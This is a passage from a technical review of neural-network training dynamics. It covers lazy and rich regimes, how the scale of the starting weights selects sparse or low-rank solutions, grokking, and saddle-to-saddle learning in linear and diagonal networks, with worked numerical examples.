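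Chizat and colleagues derived a criterion of this kind for almost any differentiable model. Training is lazy if the starting error times the curvature of the output, divided by the square of the output's slope, is much less than 1, where curvature and slope are taken with respect to the weights. If the output starts at zero, multiplying it by α divides this ratio by α. For large α, both the distance the weights move and the difference between the network's outputs and those of its linear approximation are then of order 1/α. In a network of q layers without biases and with linear or ReLU units, multiplying all the starting weights by c has the same effect as multiplying the output by c^q, so large starting weights also cause lazy learning.

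They then tested whether lazy networks perform well. In one experiment, two-layer ReLU networks with 100 inputs learned to imitate a network with three hidden units. With α = 1/√m, the networks generalised poorly as m grew, while with α = 1/m the test error stayed close to zero. In another experiment, they trained wide convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary versions of VGG-11 and ResNet classified 89.7 and 91.0 per cent of the test images correctly. With the output factor raised to ten million, accuracy fell to 61.7 and 56.7 per cent, below the 84.2 per cent of an older method that uses random, untrained features.

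Part of this gap arose because the lazy networks fit their training images poorly, which has nothing to do with features. They reached only 61.0 and 55.0 per cent on those images, because K had many tiny eigenvalues and the errors along those directions hardly shrank. Another group's specially designed lazy network had reached 77.4 per cent. Still, the experiments show that the ordinary versions of these networks were far from lazy, even though in theory they would become lazy if their layers were wide enough.

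### Both regimes in one equation

The two-weight network from the 2014 solution contains both regimes. If λ stands for the conserved imbalance a² − b², a mode of strength u follows

τ du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²) (s − u)

The square root equals a² + b², so it is the kernel. If λ is zero, the kernel is 2u, which grows with the mode and produces the S-shaped curve. If |λ| is much larger than 2s, the kernel stays close to |λ| and the gap to the target shrinks as e^(−|λ|t/τ). The table shows u for s = 1, τ = 1 and u0 = 0.001.

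| Time t | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.097 | 0.634 |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.186 | 0.867 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.429 | 0.994 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.738 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 0.966 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.288 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.749 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.957 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Growth of the kernel | 1,000-fold | 2.2-fold | 2% |

With λ = 10, the large weight a rises only from 3.16 to 3.18, while b rises from almost zero to 0.31. The network therefore behaves like a single trainable weight attached to a fixed feature.

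Large imbalance also makes every mode close half its gap in about τ ln 2/|λ|, whatever its strength. The network therefore loses the stages and most of the benefit of early stopping, like a network without a hidden layer.

### How the starting scale selects a solution

If there are fewer examples than weights, many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and the starting weights influence which one the network finds. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out this influence exactly for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own hidden units, so the weight matrices are diagonal. Their network computes Σβᵢxᵢ with βᵢ = vᵢ² − wᵢ², and all the v and w start at the same value w₀. The output therefore starts at zero, but the weights don't start at a saddle point.

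Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to βᵢ. Gradient flow gives dvᵢ/dt = −2gᵢvᵢ and dwᵢ/dt = 2gᵢwᵢ, so the product vᵢwᵢ stays at w₀² while the ratio of the two weights changes. It follows that

βᵢ = 2w₀² sinh(zᵢ)

where zᵢ is −4 times the integral of gᵢ over time. Each gᵢ is a sum over the training examples of the error times input i, so the vector z is always a weighted sum of the training inputs. Among all the solutions that fit the data, the only one of this form is the one that minimises a penalty whose slope with respect to βᵢ is arcsinh(βᵢ/2w₀²). For large w₀ this slope is proportional to βᵢ, as it is for a sum of squares, and the network finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. For small w₀ the slope is almost the same for all nonzero βᵢ, as it is for a sum of absolute values. Minimising that sum favours sparse solutions, in which most of the βᵢ are zero.

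Suppose the only training example has inputs (2, 1) and target 2. Any β with 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 fits it. The solution with the smallest Euclidean norm is (0.8, 0.4), and the sparse solution is (1, 0).

| Starting weight w₀ | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

The sparse limit can be much harder to reach than this. With inputs (1.1, 1) and a target of 1.1, β₂ is still 0.32 when w₀ = 0.01, and w₀ must be about 10⁻¹¹ to bring β₂ down to 0.01. Woodworth and colleagues proved that reaching the sparse limit requires an exponentially small w₀ on some problems, whereas a moderately large w₀ is enough to reach the Euclidean limit. With three or more layers, the two limits stay the same, but w₀ no longer has to be exponentially small.

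The size of the starting weights matters most when few inputs are relevant. If only r of d inputs affect the target, learning takes on the order of r log d examples in the sparse limit and on the order of d in the Euclidean limit. But a smaller w₀ starts the network closer to the saddle at zero, which slows training. Woodworth and colleagues therefore recommend the largest starting weights that still let the network generalise. In their experiments with deep nonlinear networks, standard starting weights were at the edge of the lazy regime.

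They also found that a network can be lazy even when its starting output is small. In a network with 10,000 hidden units and random weights of standard deviation 0.03, positive and negative contributions to the output largely cancel, so it starts at around 0.09. The squares in the kernel K do not cancel, so K starts at 18 and grows by only 0.6 per cent while the network learns a mode of strength 1.

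### Solutions for unaligned weights

The 2014 solution assumes starting weights that match the task's modes. Braun, Dominé and colleagues (2022), in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, dropped this assumption by returning to Fukumizu's matrix Riccati equation for balanced weights. They rewrote its solution to contain only decaying exponentials, which makes it numerically stable, and extended it to networks with different numbers of inputs and outputs.

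One special case is simple enough to work through. Let A be a square matrix, and let the two layers be A and its transpose when written in the task's own input and output directions. The diagonal entries of P = AᵀA are then the mode strengths, and the off-diagonal entries are crosstalk, the output that one mode's input produces along another mode's direction. With S the diagonal matrix of target strengths and τ = 1,

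P(t) = [e^(−St) P(0)⁻¹ e^(−St) + (I − e^(−2St)) S⁻¹]⁻¹

When both modes of the task with strengths 3 and 1 start at 0.001 with crosstalk of 0.0005, the crosstalk grows with the strong mode, peaks at about 0.05 near t = 1.45 and then dies away. The strong mode rises almost exactly when the aligned formula predicts, while the weak mode reaches half strength at t = 3.60 instead of the predicted 3.45. This confirms, for balanced weights, why the 2014 formula worked so well from small random starts.

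If a mode starts with the wrong sign, balanced weights approach the saddle at zero but never cross it, a problem Shamir noted for layers with one unit. Braun and colleagues' simulations eventually escaped because of small numerical errors, but only after a long delay. An imbalance solves the problem because √(λ² + 4u²) stays positive at u = 0.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the unbalanced case when W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ is λ times the identity matrix (they define λ with the opposite sign), so that every direction in the hidden layer has the same imbalance. As λ goes from zero to large positive or negative values, the learning curves change from sigmoids to exponentials, as in the two-weight equation. The layer that starts large ends up close to a multiple of the identity and contains almost no information about the task, while the layer that starts small takes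 on the task's structure but its weights remain small.

Dominé and colleagues argue that their condition is realistic because each entry of the difference matrix approaches its value in λI as randomly initialised layers get wider. But this does not bring the matrix as a whole close to λI. With three layers of equal width, the standard scaling gives λ = 0 on average, while the eigenvalues of W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ each range from about 0 to 4. The two matrices are independent, so these spreads do not cancel when one is subtracted from the other, and some hidden directions stay far from balanced however wide the network is.

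Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, examined which layer should start larger. They solved a network with a single hidden unit and one output, a(w·x), for any starting weights and for different learning rates in the two layers. Suppose the target map has length 1 and w starts at 60 degrees to it. If a is 10 and w is tiny, w moves straight to the solution within about 0.05 units of time. If w has length 10 and a is zero, a adjusts within about 0.05 units to the best value for the current direction of w, leaving a loss of 0.375. Then w turns towards the target so slowly that the loss takes about 80 more units to halve. In this second case, training starts lazy and becomes rich much later, because the network cannot fit the task with w fixed.

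Large starting weights in the second layer make a linear network learn fast but lazily. In a ReLU network, they can make learning both fast and rich, because quick changes in the first layer also change which inputs activate each hidden unit. Kunin and colleagues trained ReLU networks to imitate a smaller one, keeping the overall scale of the starting weights equally small. The hidden units aligned with those of the smaller network when the second layer started with larger weights than the first, but not when the first layer's weights were larger. They also report that starting later layers with larger weights reduced the number of examples needed to learn hierarchical data and made the early layers of convolutional networks easier to interpret.

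None of these solutions covers independent Gaussian starting weights, the usual choice in practice. Yarotsky and colleagues approached that case by expanding the loss in powers of t. For suitable targets, each coefficient, averaged over the starting weights, is a polynomial in the size p of the target matrix, the number H of hidden units and the variance σ² of the weights. They represented the terms by diagrams, kept those that dominate when p and H are large, and summed the series. For a network that learns the identity matrix with two separate layers, training is lazy if Hσ² is large and rich if Hσ² stays of order 1 while H grows much faster than p. This agrees with the kernel of the wide network above, which starts at about 2Hσ².

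Lazy learning is impossible if the two layers share their weights, so that the network computes UUᵀ. The kernel then depends on the weights only through UUᵀ, so it cannot stay constant while the output changes. For this network, Yarotsky and colleagues found an explicit formula for the average loss throughout training, and it closely matched simulations with p = 512 and 256 to 1,024 hidden units. They have not proved that summing the series is valid in general. The modes of the identity target also all have equal strength, so the formula does not show the order in which a network learns different modes.

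| Solution | Starting weights | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Saxe and colleagues (2014) | Aligned with the task | Whitened inputs |
| Braun and colleagues | Balanced, with no mode of reversed sign | Whitened inputs; full-rank task and starting map |
| Dominé and colleagues | The same imbalance in every hidden direction | Whitened inputs; hidden layer as wide as the smaller of input and output |
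| Kunin and colleagues | Any, except those that lead to a saddle | Whitened inputs; one hidden unit and one output |
| Yarotsky and colleagues | Independent Gaussian | Identity target; average loss for very large networks; no general proof |

### Fast learning with a rich result

A smooth, fast loss curve is often taken as a sign of lazy learning, but Braun and colleagues showed that it proves nothing of the kind. Balance and a perfect fit together determine the final hidden layer, whatever the size of the starting weights. If W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂ and W₂W₁ = M, then

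(W₁ᵀW₁)² = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = MᵀM

The matrix W₁ᵀW₁ contains the similarities between the hidden activities for different inputs, so these similarities must reflect the task. The table uses the earlier two-example task with M = (2, 1; 1, 2), and W₁ starts as five times the identity. It compares a second layer that starts at the same value with one that starts at zero.

| | Both layers start at 5 | Second layer starts at 0 |
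|---|---|---|
| Loss at t = 0 | 530 | 5 |
| Loss at t = 0.1 | 10.7 | 0.032 |
| Loss at t = 1 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| Similarity of the two hidden activities at the start (cosine) | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity at the end | 0.50 | 0.006 |

Neither loss curve has a plateau, and both networks end with the same input-output map, but only the balanced network's first layer has learned what the two examples have in common. Braun and colleagues found the same contrast in a task with eight living things. Large random weights gave a fast exponential curve and similarities unrelated to the task, while large balanced weights gave an equally fast curve and the right similarities. Determining whether a network has learned lazily therefore requires measuring its kernel or its hidden layer. Kunin and colleagues, for example, use one minus the cosine between the kernels at two times.

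### Grokking

In 2022 Power and colleagues reported that a network can fit its training data early, generalise badly for a long time, and then suddenly start to generalise well. They called this grokking. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that the network first fits the data lazily with its starting features and only later learns better ones.

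Kumar and colleagues' main test case is a two-layer network that learns the square of one hidden direction in a D-dimensional input. The starting kernel represents such functions poorly, so a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples, while a rich one needs only on the order of D. With a number of examples between these two, a lazy network can fit the training set but cannot generalise. Kumar and colleagues multiplied the output by a factor α, as Chizat and colleagues had done. Raising α lengthened the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss, and a small α removed it. In the limit of infinite α, the network never generalised well.

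Earlier explanations attributed grokking to weight decay, a common training method that steadily pulls all weights towards zero. Kumar and colleagues used no weight decay, and the total size of the weights rose during grokking, both in this task and in modular arithmetic. They argue that large starting weights seemed to cause grokking only because they make a network lazy. Their evidence is that scaling the output or the targets instead has the same effect. Changing α alone also made grokking disappear in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation between weight size and delay. Grokking also requires a data set of the right size, since with enough examples the training and test losses fall together.

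Weight decay can still move a network from lazy to rich learning, as the diagonal network above shows. Suppose only the first input matters, so the true map is (1, 0), and training starts from w₀ = 10. The network fits its one example within about 0.002 units of time and arrives at (0.8, 0.4). Without weight decay it would stay there. If decay shrinks every weight at the rate μ, the product vᵢwᵢ falls as e^(−2μt) instead of staying constant, while z remains a weighted sum of the training inputs. At time t, the network therefore has nearly the solution it would have reached from the smaller starting weight w₀e^(−μt). With μ = 0.001, it reaches (0.95, 0.10) at about t = 4,600. The squared distance from the true map falls from 0.20 to 0.012 over this period, although the training error is close to zero almost from the beginning.

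*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the same two phases, fast convergence to the lazy solution and then a slow drift to the rich one, for a wider class of models. In its account, weight decay triggers or speeds up the transition, which tends to come later and less sharply without it. This is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' experiments, in which the lazy phase leaves some training error that continues to change the features even without decay.

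Researchers still disagree about the role of weight size. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) accepts the lazy-to-rich account but considers the causal link between weight size and delayed generalisation unclear. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple linear models first, suggests that grokking depends on the size of the starting weights relative to the target. On this view, grokking results from a poor choice of starting weights, and smaller starting weights or larger targets would avoid the delay. The balance between layers also matters. Kunin and colleagues shortened the time to grokking in modular arithmetic by giving the later layers larger starting weights.

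## Small starting weights: low-rank solutions and movement from saddle to saddle, 2017 to 2026

When many solutions fit the training data, the starting weights affect which one a network learns. Diagonal linear networks that start from very small weights learn sparse solutions. Ordinary linear networks similarly tend to learn end-to-end matrices of low rank, meaning matrices with few nonzero singular values. This is an implicit bias, because the loss has no term that favours low rank. Researchers first tried to explain it as the minimisation of a norm, a measure of a matrix's overall size. A better explanation came from following the weights during training. They pass near one saddle point after another, and the rank of the end-to-end matrix typically increases each time.

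Much of this research uses matrix completion, in which a network sees some entries of a matrix and has to predict the rest. The matrix might contain film ratings, with a row for each viewer and a column for each film. A linear network with one hidden layer can learn the task by adjusting W₂W₁ until it matches the known entries. The training loss is then zero whatever values the network gives the unknown entries, but only some values are good predictions. If a 2 × 2 matrix has 1 and 2 in its first row and 2 at the start of its second, the missing entry must be 4 for the matrix to have rank one.

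### The nuclear-norm conjecture

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, trained a symmetric version of this network, X = UUᵀ, with U large enough for X to have full rank. In one experiment, the true matrix was 50 × 50 with rank 2, and the training data were 300 weighted sums of its entries. Many other matrices also fitted the data, because a symmetric matrix of this size has 1,275 independent entries. Gradient descent with small steps and small starting weights still came close to the true matrix.

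The solutions also had a small nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Minimising this sum favours low rank, just as minimising a sum of absolute values favours sparsity. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, as the starting weights shrink to zero, gradient flow always reaches the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the data.

They proved this for measurements that commute. Each weighted sum has a matrix A of its own weights, and the proof requires that multiplying any two of these matrices gives the same result in either order. With a single measurement and a start of X = αI, gradient flow gives each eigenvalue of X the form

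α e^(2za)

where a is the corresponding eigenvalue of A, and z accumulates the remaining error over time. Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) as A, with eigenvalues 3 and 1, and let the target be 3. From α = 0.001, the eigenvalues of X end at 0.997 and 0.010. From α = 0.000001, they end at 1.000 and 0.0001. The limit has rank one and a nuclear norm of 1, whereas a solution that used only the weaker direction would have a nuclear norm of 3.

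If the measurements don't commute, the order in which training corrects their errors matters, and X no longer has this simple form. The measurements in matrix completion generally don't commute.

### How singular values grow

In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) reported experiments that did not fit the conjecture. They completed 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 with linear networks of two, three and four weight matrices. With enough known entries, all the networks and a standard algorithm that minimises the nuclear norm recovered the true matrix. With fewer entries, the networks made smaller errors than the algorithm. Their solutions had larger nuclear norms than the algorithm's but were closer to low rank, and the tendency toward low rank was stronger with three matrices than with two.

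The balanced end-to-end equation explains why depth matters. Let uᵣ be a singular value of the current end-to-end matrix W, with output direction pᵣ and input direction qᵣ, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. Since pᵣ and qᵣ are unit vectors, their rotation does not change uᵣ to first order, and uᵣ changes at the rate pᵣᵀ(dW/dt)qᵣ. Substituting the end-to-end equation gives

duᵣ/dt = −L uᵣ^(2 − 2/L) pᵣᵀGqᵣ

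For whitened inputs and aligned weights, −pᵣᵀGqᵣ equals s − u, which recovers the depth equation. Arora and colleagues proved the general version for any analytic loss, including the matrix completion loss, and for singular directions that rotate during training. The factor uᵣ^(2 − 2/L) makes large singular values grow faster and small ones grow more slowly.

Suppose that two singular values start at the same strength u0, their directions stay fixed, and the gradient pulls one twice as hard as the other. When the stronger one reaches 1, the weaker one has reached:

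| Weight matrices L | u0 = 0.001 | u0 = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.0000078 |
| 4 | 0.0038 | 0.0000040 |

With two matrices, the result depends heavily on the size of the starting weights, whereas with three, the weaker singular value is already negligible at u0 = 0.001. This fits the completion experiments, where smaller starting weights lowered the effective rank of the two-matrix network's solutions but made no visible difference to the three-matrix network's.

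Arora and colleagues extended the proof of the conjecture for commuting measurements to networks of every depth, so deep networks also minimise the nuclear norm on those tasks. But they suspected that no single norm could describe the bias in general.

### A task in which every norm grows

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, confirmed that suspicion with a 2 × 2 matrix. Its top-left entry, x, is missing, the two entries next to it are 1, and the bottom-right entry is 0. Every completion has determinant −1, so its rank is always 2, but the matrix comes closer to rank one as x grows. The effective rank in the table measures this. It is a continuous version of rank, based on how evenly the sum of the singular values is divided among them.

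| Missing entry x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.00 |

Keeping any norm small requires x to stay small, whereas a low effective rank requires x to go to infinity. Training therefore has to favour either a small norm or a low effective rank.

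The singular-value equation implies that, with two or more matrices, a singular value shrinks at a rate that falls at least in proportion to its size. It therefore never reaches zero, and the determinant of W never changes sign. Let y and z be the network's current values for the two known 1s, w its value for the known 0, and x its value for the unknown entry. If the determinant is positive at the start, xw stays larger than yz throughout training. As y and z approach 1 and w approaches 0, the size of x must grow without limit. Once the three known entries are all within 0.01 of their targets, the size of x exceeds 0.98/0.01 = 98.

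The theorem covers only starts with a positive determinant, which make up half of all random starts, however small the weights. It also assumes balanced weights. The only case in which Razin and Cohen proved that the loss reaches zero is that of two matrices whose product starts as a multiple of the identity. For other cases they relied on experiments, in which the missing entry grew as the loss fell. The effect also does not require the 0 entry to be exactly 0. If that entry is 0.01 instead, the same starts lead to an x of at least 100, although much smaller values also fit the data.

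This example does not strictly refute the nuclear-norm conjecture, which presupposes that training ends at a finite matrix.

### Greedy low-rank learning

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) provided the refutation in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*. Their example is a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix with three known entries and their mirror images. The entry in row 1, column 3 is 1, and the entries in row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 3 are both 100. Multiplying the column (1, 100, 1, 100) by its own transpose gives a rank-one matrix that fits these entries and has a nuclear norm of 20,002. A rank-two matrix also fits, with a nuclear norm of 400, but gradient flow converges to the rank-one matrix as the starting weights shrink to zero.

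Near W = 0 the gradient is almost constant, so a symmetric network W = UUᵀ follows dW/dt ≈ QW + WQ, where Q is the negative gradient at W = 0. The part of W along the top eigenvector of Q grows fastest. If W starts small enough, the other parts are still negligible when this one becomes large, so W is nearly rank-one. It then moves among rank-one matrices until it reaches a local minimum of the loss among them. If the data are not yet fitted, this point is a saddle of the full loss, and W leaves it along the top eigenvector of the negative gradient there, which adds one to the rank.

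Li and colleagues wrote this process down as an algorithm, greedy low-rank learning. It trains a rank-one matrix to convergence, adds a tiny new component in the best direction, trains the rank-two matrix, and continues until the loss cannot fall further. In their experiments with 20 × 20 matrices of rank 3, gradient descent followed the algorithm's path more closely when the starting weights were smaller.

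If all the entries are known, this is the same staged learning as in the 2014 solution. The greedy account extends it to tasks with missing entries, where there is no fixed set of modes and each stage determines the direction of the next.

The proof is complete for the first stage if Q's largest eigenvalue is positive and unique. If the first stage already fits the data, as in the 4 × 4 example, the proof covers all of training. For later stages, Li and colleagues assume that when W arrives at each saddle, a large enough share of its remaining deviation lies along the best escape direction. They expect this to hold generically but leave a justification to future work.

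They also analysed the effect of depth. Suppose a rank-one solution exists and training starts from α times the identity, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be the largest and second-largest eigenvalues of Q. With two matrices, the unwanted remainder at the end of training is of order α^(1 − μ₂/μ₁), by an informal argument. They proved that with three or more it is of order α. For μ₂ = μ₁/2 and α = 0.000001, the two-matrix expression is 0.001, as in the table of singular values above. Adding a third matrix therefore makes low rank much easier to reach, but adding a fourth or fifth helps little more.

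### From saddle to saddle in deep linear networks

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, followed the weights instead of the end-to-end matrix. They first asked where a random start lies in the loss landscape when the weights have variance w^(−γ), where w is the width of the hidden layers. For γ below 1, a wide network starts close to a global minimum and far from every saddle, and it learns lazily. For γ above 1, it starts close to a saddle and far from every global minimum. The usual scaled random weights have γ = 1, where plateaus can still occur but do not grow longer with width.

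To study training that starts near a saddle, they fixed the width, multiplied random weights by α and let α go to zero. They proved that gradient flow leaves the origin along the path of a network with only one unit per layer, embedded in the full network by a rotation. This requires the gradient at zero to have a single largest singular value. The result holds with probability 1 for two or three weight matrices. For more matrices, the proof guarantees a probability of only at least ½, because it does not rule out gradient flow getting stuck near the origin. Unlike most results of this kind, this one does not need balanced weights.

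The time to escape grows as ln(1/α) with two matrices and as α^(−(L−2)) with L > 2. This agrees with the waiting times from the depth equation, because a product of L weights of size α has strength α^L.

At the end of this path, the network reaches a point that is optimal for one unit per layer but is a saddle for the wider network, unless it already solves the task. Jacot and colleagues conjectured that the network then leaves along a path of width two, reaches a saddle of rank two, and so on until it reaches a global minimum. They named two obstacles to a proof. The first is that training might approach a saddle from an unfavourable direction, which a little added noise would prevent. The second is that, with three or more matrices, the later saddles have upward curvature in some directions and none in the escape directions, so the argument used at the origin does not apply.

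Their experiments supported the conjecture. As a network with four weight matrices learned to complete a 10 × 10 rank-3 matrix, its loss plateaued three times. In another task, networks completed a 30 × 30 rank-1 matrix from 20 per cent of its entries. With large starting weights, the solutions had almost full rank and predicted the missing entries no better than a guess of zero. With small starting weights, the test error was close to zero.

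### The full sequence in diagonal networks

Mathematicians have proved the whole sequence of jumps for diagonal linear networks. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, described how these networks pick up inputs incrementally, a process Berthier (2022) also studied in *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks*. Boix-Adsera, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, proved that, under certain assumptions, models with diagonal weights add at most one new coordinate per stage. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, gave the most complete result for two layers. They determined every saddle that gradient flow visits and the time of every jump, with almost no assumptions about the data, and proved that the path ends at the solution with the smallest sum of absolute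 weights.

The formula βᵢ = 2w₀² sinh(zᵢ) from the previous section shows how the jumps arise. Each zᵢ adds up the correlation between input i and the remaining error over time. While zᵢ is between −2 ln(1/w₀) and 2 ln(1/w₀), βᵢ is practically zero. When zᵢ reaches either threshold, βᵢ becomes noticeably nonzero, with the same sign as zᵢ, and the active weights quickly settle at the values that minimize the loss without changing their signs. The loss then stays flat until another zᵢ reaches a threshold.

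Consider two training examples, one with inputs (1, −3) and target 3, the other with inputs (0, 1) and target 1. The only exact solution is β = (6, 1). At the start, the correlations with the target are 3 for the first input and −8 for the second, so the second weight appears first, with the wrong sign. In the limit of small w₀, with time in units of ½ ln(1/w₀), the stages are:

| Time | β₁ | β₂ | Loss |
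|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.13 to 1.17 | 0 | −0.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.17 to 3.17 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After 3.17 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

When the first weight appears, the second would need to become positive, but it can only return to zero because its counter still has to move from the negative threshold to the positive one. The number of active weights therefore goes from 0 to 1, stays at 1 and then rises to 2. A greedy rule that adds one weight and refits all of them would go straight from the second row to the last. Pesme and Flammarion's theorem covers such cases, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, credit them with showing that the greedy low-rank picture does not extend to diagonal networks. The counters also show how Li and colleagues' assumption about later saddles can fail. The next weight to appear is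 the one whose counter reaches a threshold first, and a counter that moved close to its threshold in earlier stages can reach it before one with a stronger current pull.

Zhao and colleagues extended the theorem to diagonal networks with three or more layers. Near zero, the time a weight needs to appear equals a distance divided by a speed, where the speed is the correlation between the weight's input and the target. The distance depends on the relative sizes of the starting weights in the different layers, and it differs for positive and negative values. For example, if the weights for one input in a three-layer network start at √2, √2 and 1 times a small scale, the distance is π/4 for a positive product and 3π/4 for a negative one.

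These distances also determine the final solution, which minimises a weighted sum of the weights' absolute values, with each weight counted in proportion to its distance. In the example, a negative weight counts three times as much as a positive one of the same size. In an ordinary two-layer diagonal network, all the distances are equal, so the direction of the starting weights stops mattering as their scale goes to zero, but it still matters in deeper diagonal networks. The theorem assumes that an exact solution exists, that no two weights tie to appear next, and that for each input a single layer has the smallest starting weight.

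### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, propose a common explanation for why many kinds of network learn in stages. They consider any layer that adds up the contributions of interchangeable units, such as hidden neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. Unit i has incoming weights uᵢ and outgoing weights vᵢ, and contributes φ(x; uᵢ)vᵢ, where φ is the unit's response to the input x.

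They first show that every point of zero gradient in a narrow network reappears in every wider one. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has reached the best solution it can express. Adding a second unit with the same incoming weights doesn't change the network's output if the two units split the original outgoing weight, say 30 per cent and 70 per cent. The gradient is still zero, because each unit's gradient is equal or proportional to one that was zero in the narrow network. One can also add a unit whose weights are all zero, if such a unit produces no output. For ReLU units, the incoming weights of the two units only need to be proportional, and for linear units, the new unit can be any linear combination of existing ones.

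Fukumizu and Amari discovered the constructions with copied and zero units in 2000. Zhang and colleagues added the proportional and linear ones. These additions matter because the saddles that networks visited in their simulations had zero, proportional or linearly dependent units rather than exact copies. In a wider network, these points can be saddles or local minima. They are always saddles in linear networks that have not yet solved the task, and also in other networks under mild conditions.

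Invariant manifolds connect the saddles. If two units have equal weights, they receive equal gradients and their weights stay equal. If a unit has zero weights and outputs zero, its weights stay at zero. Proportional ReLU units stay proportional, and linearly dependent linear units stay dependent. On such a manifold, the network can compute only what a narrower network could. Zhang and colleagues call the width of that narrower network the number of effective units.

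In each stage of training, the network slowly escapes a saddle with h effective units, then quickly approaches another with h + 1, staying close to the manifold that joins them. The meaning of simplicity therefore depends on the architecture. Early in training, a linear network computes a low-rank map, a ReLU network computes a function with few kinks, and an attention model computes a function that a few heads could compute.

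### Separation between directions or between units

The manifolds exist for any starting weights, but training follows them only if something steers it there. Zhang and colleagues found two mechanisms.

In a two-layer network whose response φ is linear in the incoming weights, all the hidden units grow along the same directions. Near zero, the weights along mode k grow as e^(sₖt), where sₖ is the mode's strength. If they start at size ε, then when the weights along the strongest mode reach order 1, those along the second are of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). For s₁ = 3, s₂ = 1 and ε = 0.001, this is about 0.01. By then every unit has turned towards the strongest mode, so the weight matrices are nearly rank one and the network acts as if it had one hidden unit, however many it contains. If the two strongest modes are equally strong, the network learns both at once and skips a stage.

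If φ is quadratic in the incoming weights, the separation is between units. This case includes linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer in which each head multiplies key weights by query weights. Growth near zero then resembles dv/dt = v², whose solution is 1/(1/v(0) − t). If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second is at 0.083 when the first reaches 1. If both start ten times smaller, the second is at 0.0089 when the first reaches 1. Under exponential growth at a common rate, it would be at 0.9 in both cases. The unit that starts largest therefore learns almost alone, while the others stay near zero until the next stage.

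Zhang and colleagues conjecture that higher powers produce the same separation between units, possibly a stronger one. A simulation with a cubic response was consistent with this conjecture.

### Tests of width, data and starting weights

Zhang and colleagues tested the two mechanisms' differing predictions with linear networks and linear self-attention. The tasks had three modes, whose strengths fell as a power of their rank and summed to 1.

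| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units or heads | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| More similar mode strengths | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |
| Equal mode strengths | Only the initial plateau remains | Plateaus shorten but remain |

More heads shorten the plateaus because their random starting weights lie closer together, so the second-largest head starts less far behind the largest. In a linear network with enough units for all the modes, plateau length depends only on the gaps between mode strengths. These results are good evidence for two separate mechanisms, since one change in the data removes the later plateaus in one architecture but not in the other.

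The framework also predicts plateaus from large starting weights, as long as those weights lie near a manifold with too few effective units. The solution for balanced weights from the previous section can illustrate this. Take the task with mode strengths 3 and 1 and a network with two hidden units. In the low-rank start, one unit has weights of 2.24 for both modes, and the other has weights of 0.0007 and −0.0007. In the full-rank start, each unit has a weight of 2.24 for a mode of its own. The two layers mirror each other in both cases. With τ = 1, the loss is:

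| Time t | Large low-rank start | Large full-rank start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.089 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.000 |
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.000 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.000 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

From the low-rank start, the loss falls fast at first and then stays near 0.5 while the network has learned only the strong mode. The second unit takes until about t = 6.6 to bring the weak mode to half strength. Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern of an exponential drop followed by plateaus and S-shaped falls in their simulations, and believe they were the first to observe it. Training can therefore go through stages even if it does not start near a saddle.

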